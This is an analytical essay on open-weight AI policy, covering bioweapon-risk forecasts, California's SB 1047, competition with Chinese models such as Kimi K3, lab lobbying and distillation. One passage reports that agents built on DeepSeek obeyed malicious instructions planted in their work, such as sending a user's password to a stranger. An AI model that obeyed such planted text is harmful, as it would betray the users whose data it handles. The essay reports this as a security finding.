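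Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. Forecasters thus underestimated the models but overestimated what beginners could do with them, which gives Jeffries some support. But after they learned the result, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such estimates are uncertain, but they are not simply made up, because forecasters revise them in response to evidence.

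Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the harm from releasing open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he guesses that releasing them would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping such models closed and well guarded. Most of this comes from a small added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", of a pandemic like Covid, which he says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total requires a probability nearer 0.3% or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. He stresses that the worst cases account for much of the harm and that the estimate is very uncertain.

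Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths, though he would not campaign for their release. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control. Jeffries can't use this argument, because it depends on the kind of probability estimate he rejects. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models.

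Greenblatt also suggests that companies that make DNA to order could check their customers and orders much more carefully, which suits Jeffries's case better. Greenblatt thinks this could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from later models that could help design new weapons. Experts in the survey estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.25%. They estimated that it would fall to 0.4% if governments required DNA screening and frontier models had closed weights and strong safeguards. Because the experts judged these measures together, their estimates don't show how much screening would achieve while weights remained open. Gounder also says that screening in the United States still has gaps.

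*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, offers a more political reason not to restrict models yet. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI will presumably make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the essay predicts that a small attack will come first and governments will react to it. It concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a small attack might never come. A ban would also come too late for weights that people had already downloaded, so waiting for a warning makes less sense for open weights than for a technology that can be recalled.

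### SB 1047

Jeffries's most detailed attack on a particular restriction is a post of 26 May 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill introduced by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill required safety measures from developers of very large models, broadly those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Jeffries called it a "de-facto ban on open source AI for advanced models" and based this claim on two of its clauses.

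One clause of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to be able to shut a model down, including all copies in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Jeffries quoted this wording correctly, and the 5 June version of the bill shows both it and its replacement. The bill defines a person as any individual or company, so the clause, read literally, covered a copy on a stranger's laptop, which no developer can switch off. Jeffries left out an exemption for models whose developers could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. But developers had to allow for later modifications to the model, so a frontier developer might have struggled to qualify.

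Jeffries was less accurate about the other clause, under which a model had a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. He took this to mean that a developer would be liable if someone fine-tuned its model into something dangerous. But the clause described what developers had to look for when they assessed a model, and did not itself make them liable for anything. He also suggested that "hazardous" covered any misuse or crime. The definition was limited to harms such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks costing at least $500 million, and it included a test of marginal risk, since the harms counted only if they would be significantly harder to cause without such a model.

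Wiener told critics that the shutdown rule covered only models in the developer's possession, as Transformer's *Wiener* reports. The text did not say so in May, but ten days after Jeffries's post the legislature limited the rule to machines held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that the amendments also exempted models released under standard licences, and made anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of its original computing power responsible for the result. Below 25%, the original developer remained responsible. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than that, so developers of open models still had reason to worry.

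Others shared Jeffries's worry. In August Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned Wiener in a letter that making the original developer liable for misuse would discourage companies from sharing their models. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, argued that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that a criminal won't use it to write a ransom note. This argument has the same weakness as the one about knives. A kidnapper can write the note just as well by hand, whereas the bill was about harms that would be much harder to cause without the model.

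Jeffries also accused Dan Hendrycks, who runs the safety group behind the bill, of lying about its purpose. Hendrycks's group said that the bill protected open source, and Jeffries called this an intentional "fabrication" meant to hide a plan to destroy open source. His evidence was the bill's wording and Hendrycks's estimate of an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone. The bill's wording in May does show that the group's description was too generous. But the legislature then rewrote the shutdown clause to spare open models, a change the bill's backers would have had little reason to allow if they secretly wanted to ban those models. Careless drafting explains the record at least as well as a lie does, and Jeffries offers no direct evidence that Hendrycks was dishonest.

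The bill passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Jeffries had made a similar argument about self-driving cars.

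## The argument from competition with China

On 17 May 2026 Jeffries shared a prediction of what would happen if the West failed to produce a strong open model. Washington would restrict Chinese models on security grounds, leaving Americans with two or three closed suppliers. About six billion people elsewhere would adopt free Chinese models by 2030, and the United States would end up isolated.

Most of the post quotes someone else, so Jeffries chose to pass on the argument but might have put it differently himself. His own "American DeepSeek" essay starts from a similar fear, that Chinese companies will release good free models faster than Meta can respond.

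The post also likens the large labs to the East India companies, the chartered firms that controlled much of Europe's trade with Asia and came to rule territory there. Governments gave those companies their monopolies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete hard with each other, so the comparison would fit only if Washington got rid of their open-weight rivals. But relying on a few suppliers is risky even without a monopoly. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), a dispute with the White House over a security flaw led to export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer. A business running a downloaded model would have kept its access during that time.

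### Western open models and the gap

The prediction assumes that there is no strong Western open model, which already looks doubtful. Five months after the post, Meta published Muse Spark Open. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model, so Chinese models may still be stronger. Europe also has open developers, such as Mistral in France. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code, which makes the model open source in the strict sense.

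Open models in general are close behind closed ones. On 1 September, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla also compared the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. It put open models about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla concludes that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours.

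Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection is very uncertain, because the gap widens whenever a closed developer releases a new model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How many people use Chinese models

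Six billion people is nearly everyone outside the United States and China, so the prediction requires almost universal adoption within four years. According to the available figures, Chinese models are popular but far from that widely used.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models had about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to August 2025, slightly more than American companies' 16%. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a large one once and serve millions of customers with it.

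OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, measures use more directly. Its *State of AI* (2025), written with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open models handled about 13% of its traffic over a year and nearly 30% in some weeks. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models and compare prices. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from a lab, and anyone running a model on their own machines.

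Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and a newer one points the other way. DeepSeek's share of visits to AI platforms fell from 5.3% to 4.0% in the year to June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. That figure covers only DeepSeek's own service, not use of its weights elsewhere. A month later, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were gaining wider adoption overseas. A great many people could also use Chinese models through other companies' products without knowing it, and none of these measures would count them.

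Even wide adoption of Chinese models might not isolate the United States. Supporters of open weights say that open models free customers from dependence on one supplier. If so, a company in Brazil or Indonesia that builds on a Chinese model can drop it when a better American one appears. The company may have to redo its fine-tuning, but switching models is much easier than replacing a country's telephone network.

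The supply of free Chinese models isn't guaranteed either. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites reports that Beijing is considering export limits on them. He also quotes Zixuan Li, a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, who said in late 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". That sounds like a strategy for winning customers, and a company may start charging once it has won them.

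### Kimi K3

The prediction that Washington would restrict Chinese models was soon tested when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. Uren notes that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, second on another index and first on a test of web design code. Moonshot said it still trailed the best proprietary models.

American officials had been considering restrictions well before this. According to PPC Land's summary of an Axios investigation, the Commerce Department had thought about adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans can't supply without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked these plans,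 but K3 strengthened the position of those who wanted restrictions. Within a week of the launch, the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were an option.

The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but argue that openness spreads the benefits of AI, strengthens competition and helps defenders. They ask Washington to fund shared datasets and tools, give researchers and startups more computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft, and the list grew to 77. OpenAI and Google signed within days,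 after their absence drew press coverage, but Anthropic did not sign.

Washington then backed away from a ban. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List and was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. This may not reflect much tolerance for open models, because the government had almost stopped using the list. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that it had added nobody since October 2025.

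In November the Commerce Department tightened Chinese developers' access to chips with a new rule, just as American labs were clamping down on distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

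A ban on using Chinese models would cut off Americans and leave everyone else free to adopt them, as Jeffries's post predicts. The post does not allow for the effect of chip controls. These slow the development of Chinese models, so people in other countries get weaker free models too. If the controls work, they will give Western developers time to catch up, but they will also leave the world with fewer good open models unless those developers release their own.

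### Whether the large labs want a ban

Jeffries claims the large labs want open models banned. His best evidence is an anonymous source in the Axios investigation, who said that leading labs "or their allies" propose a ban to the administration every three to five months. David Sacks, the White House adviser, made the same accusation publicly. But the source named no lab, and an ally could be an investor or a think tank acting on its own.

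The labs' public positions contradict the claim. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, and Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that his company "has never advocated for a ban". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would be useless for security, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He admitted that the ban would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

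Public statements are weak evidence of what lobbyists say in private, and the companies on both sides have money at stake. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other developers' models, want those models to be cheap. She suggests that OpenAI may simply not want the government to decide which models companies can offer.

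Amodei does want rules that would make open development harder. He proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, replied in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic wants to outlaw whatever makes open models good.

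Masnick exaggerates, but a safety test could amount to a ban on some open models. Suppose a model can help make a biological weapon once someone has removed its safeguards. A closed developer could pass the test by showing that its filters work, but an open developer could not rely on filters and would have to remove the capability itself or keep the weights private. Amodei says testing should settle whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he mentions research on new training methods that might help. If those methods fail, mandatory testing would stop the release of the most capable open models. That restriction would be easier to defend than a ban on all open models because it would be based on evidence of danger, but Jeffries would presumably oppose it.

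Sacks calls the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argues in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that waiting for approval would handicap American developers because China would not adopt the same rules. Amodei agrees that testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest, but nobody has secured such an agreement.

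Jeffries's claim is therefore too strong. There is an anonymous report that somebody lobbied for a ban, and good evidence that Anthropic supports rules that would burden open developers, especially Chinese ones. Neither shows that the large labs as a group want open models banned.

### Distillation

The dispute over distillation matters because distillation affects how much China gains from American research. Amodei argues that it takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly evade the limits on chips. He doesn't think it can put them ahead, but says it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. Anthropic bans the accounts responsible, but the operators use large numbers of fake accounts, and the company often finds them only after they have collected a lot of material. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic also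 stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which is one way to extract a model's reasoning.

Others doubt that distillation explains K3's performance. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that it can't "be explained away by distillation". His opinion carries some weight because his employer would benefit from blaming distillation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also thinks that people overstate distillation's effect. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he credits the Chinese labs with abundant talent and enough computing power, but adds that they focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American labs do. China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusation outright and argues that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

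If Ball and Lambert are right, keeping American weights private holds China back less than Amodei hopes, which strengthens Jeffries's case. His case is weaker if Amodei is right, because a Chinese company that now needs thousands of fake accounts to copy a closed model could download an open one and distil it on its own machines, and nobody could cut it off. Publishing an American frontier model would give Chinese developers more than they could get through those accounts.

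### What American open weights give China

China's army has already used American weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it. Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was spending so heavily on its own models.

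Meta's reply has become more convincing with time. The Chinese army can now use K3, so it would gain little from an American open model unless that model was clearly ahead of anything China had. Amodei mainly fears a model trained in secret for the Chinese army. That project wouldn't depend on open weights, but a published American frontier model would give it a better starting point.

### Who pays for frontier research

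Ball has also raised the concern that open models may reduce the revenue that pays for frontier research. Suppose a lab needs a year of sales to recover the cost of a model, and a free model of the same quality appears after four months. For the remaining eight months, the lab must cut its prices or offer something better. If it can't earn enough, it will spend less on the next model.

There is little sign of this so far. Axios reported at the end of July that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices, and investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Ben Thompson, a technology business analyst, predicts in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026) that "the frontier labs will be fine". K3 was only days old when he wrote, so it's too early to be sure. Price competition also has benefits. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that everyone in the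 business would welcome some pressure on prices, given how much companies are spending on AI.

Funding is also a problem for Jeffries's own side. Lambert writes that it's still unclear which business strategies can support Western open models. Meta can give models away because it earns its money elsewhere, and Nvidia gains when more people need chips, but a startup that sells only its model has no other business to cover the expense.

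### Censorship and security flaws

Chinese models may also be worse for the people who use them. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Chinese government's misleading narratives as American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, such as an order to send a user's password to a stranger. These results are old and cover one developer, so they may not apply to K3.

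Open weights offer some protection. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to China, and it can fine-tune the model to remove censorship, as Perplexity did with R1. But the company can only correct problems it knows about, and without the training data, it would struggle to find a flaw that someone had hidden.

These flaws strengthen Jeffries's argument because they are a reason to want a good Western alternative. If the world is going to build on free models, it would be better off with some that Beijing hasn't censored.

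### Building open models without releasing every frontier model

To compete with China, the West needs open models at least as good as the free Chinese ones. American developers can provide these without publishing their best models, because the best Chinese open models are some months behind those. Thompson similarly argues that the United States should make open alternatives possible while the frontier labs continue with their closed models. Even the signatories of the July letter expect most organisations to use efficient, specialised models for everyday work and to save frontier models for the hardest problems.

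An American developer could therefore publish a model once Chinese companies had released something comparable. The release would compete with China's models for users while giving criminals and the Chinese army little they didn't already have. Open models lag closed ones by months, and defenders would keep most of that time to prepare. Meta did something close to this in October, when it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 just after launching the more advanced Muse Wonder.

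Jeffries could object that a country that always waits for China to go first will never lead in open models, and that developers abroad will get used to Chinese ones in the meantime. That is a fair criticism of waiting too long. It is a reason to release strong models a little sooner, perhaps slightly ahead of the Chinese ones, but not to publish every frontier model on the day it is ready.
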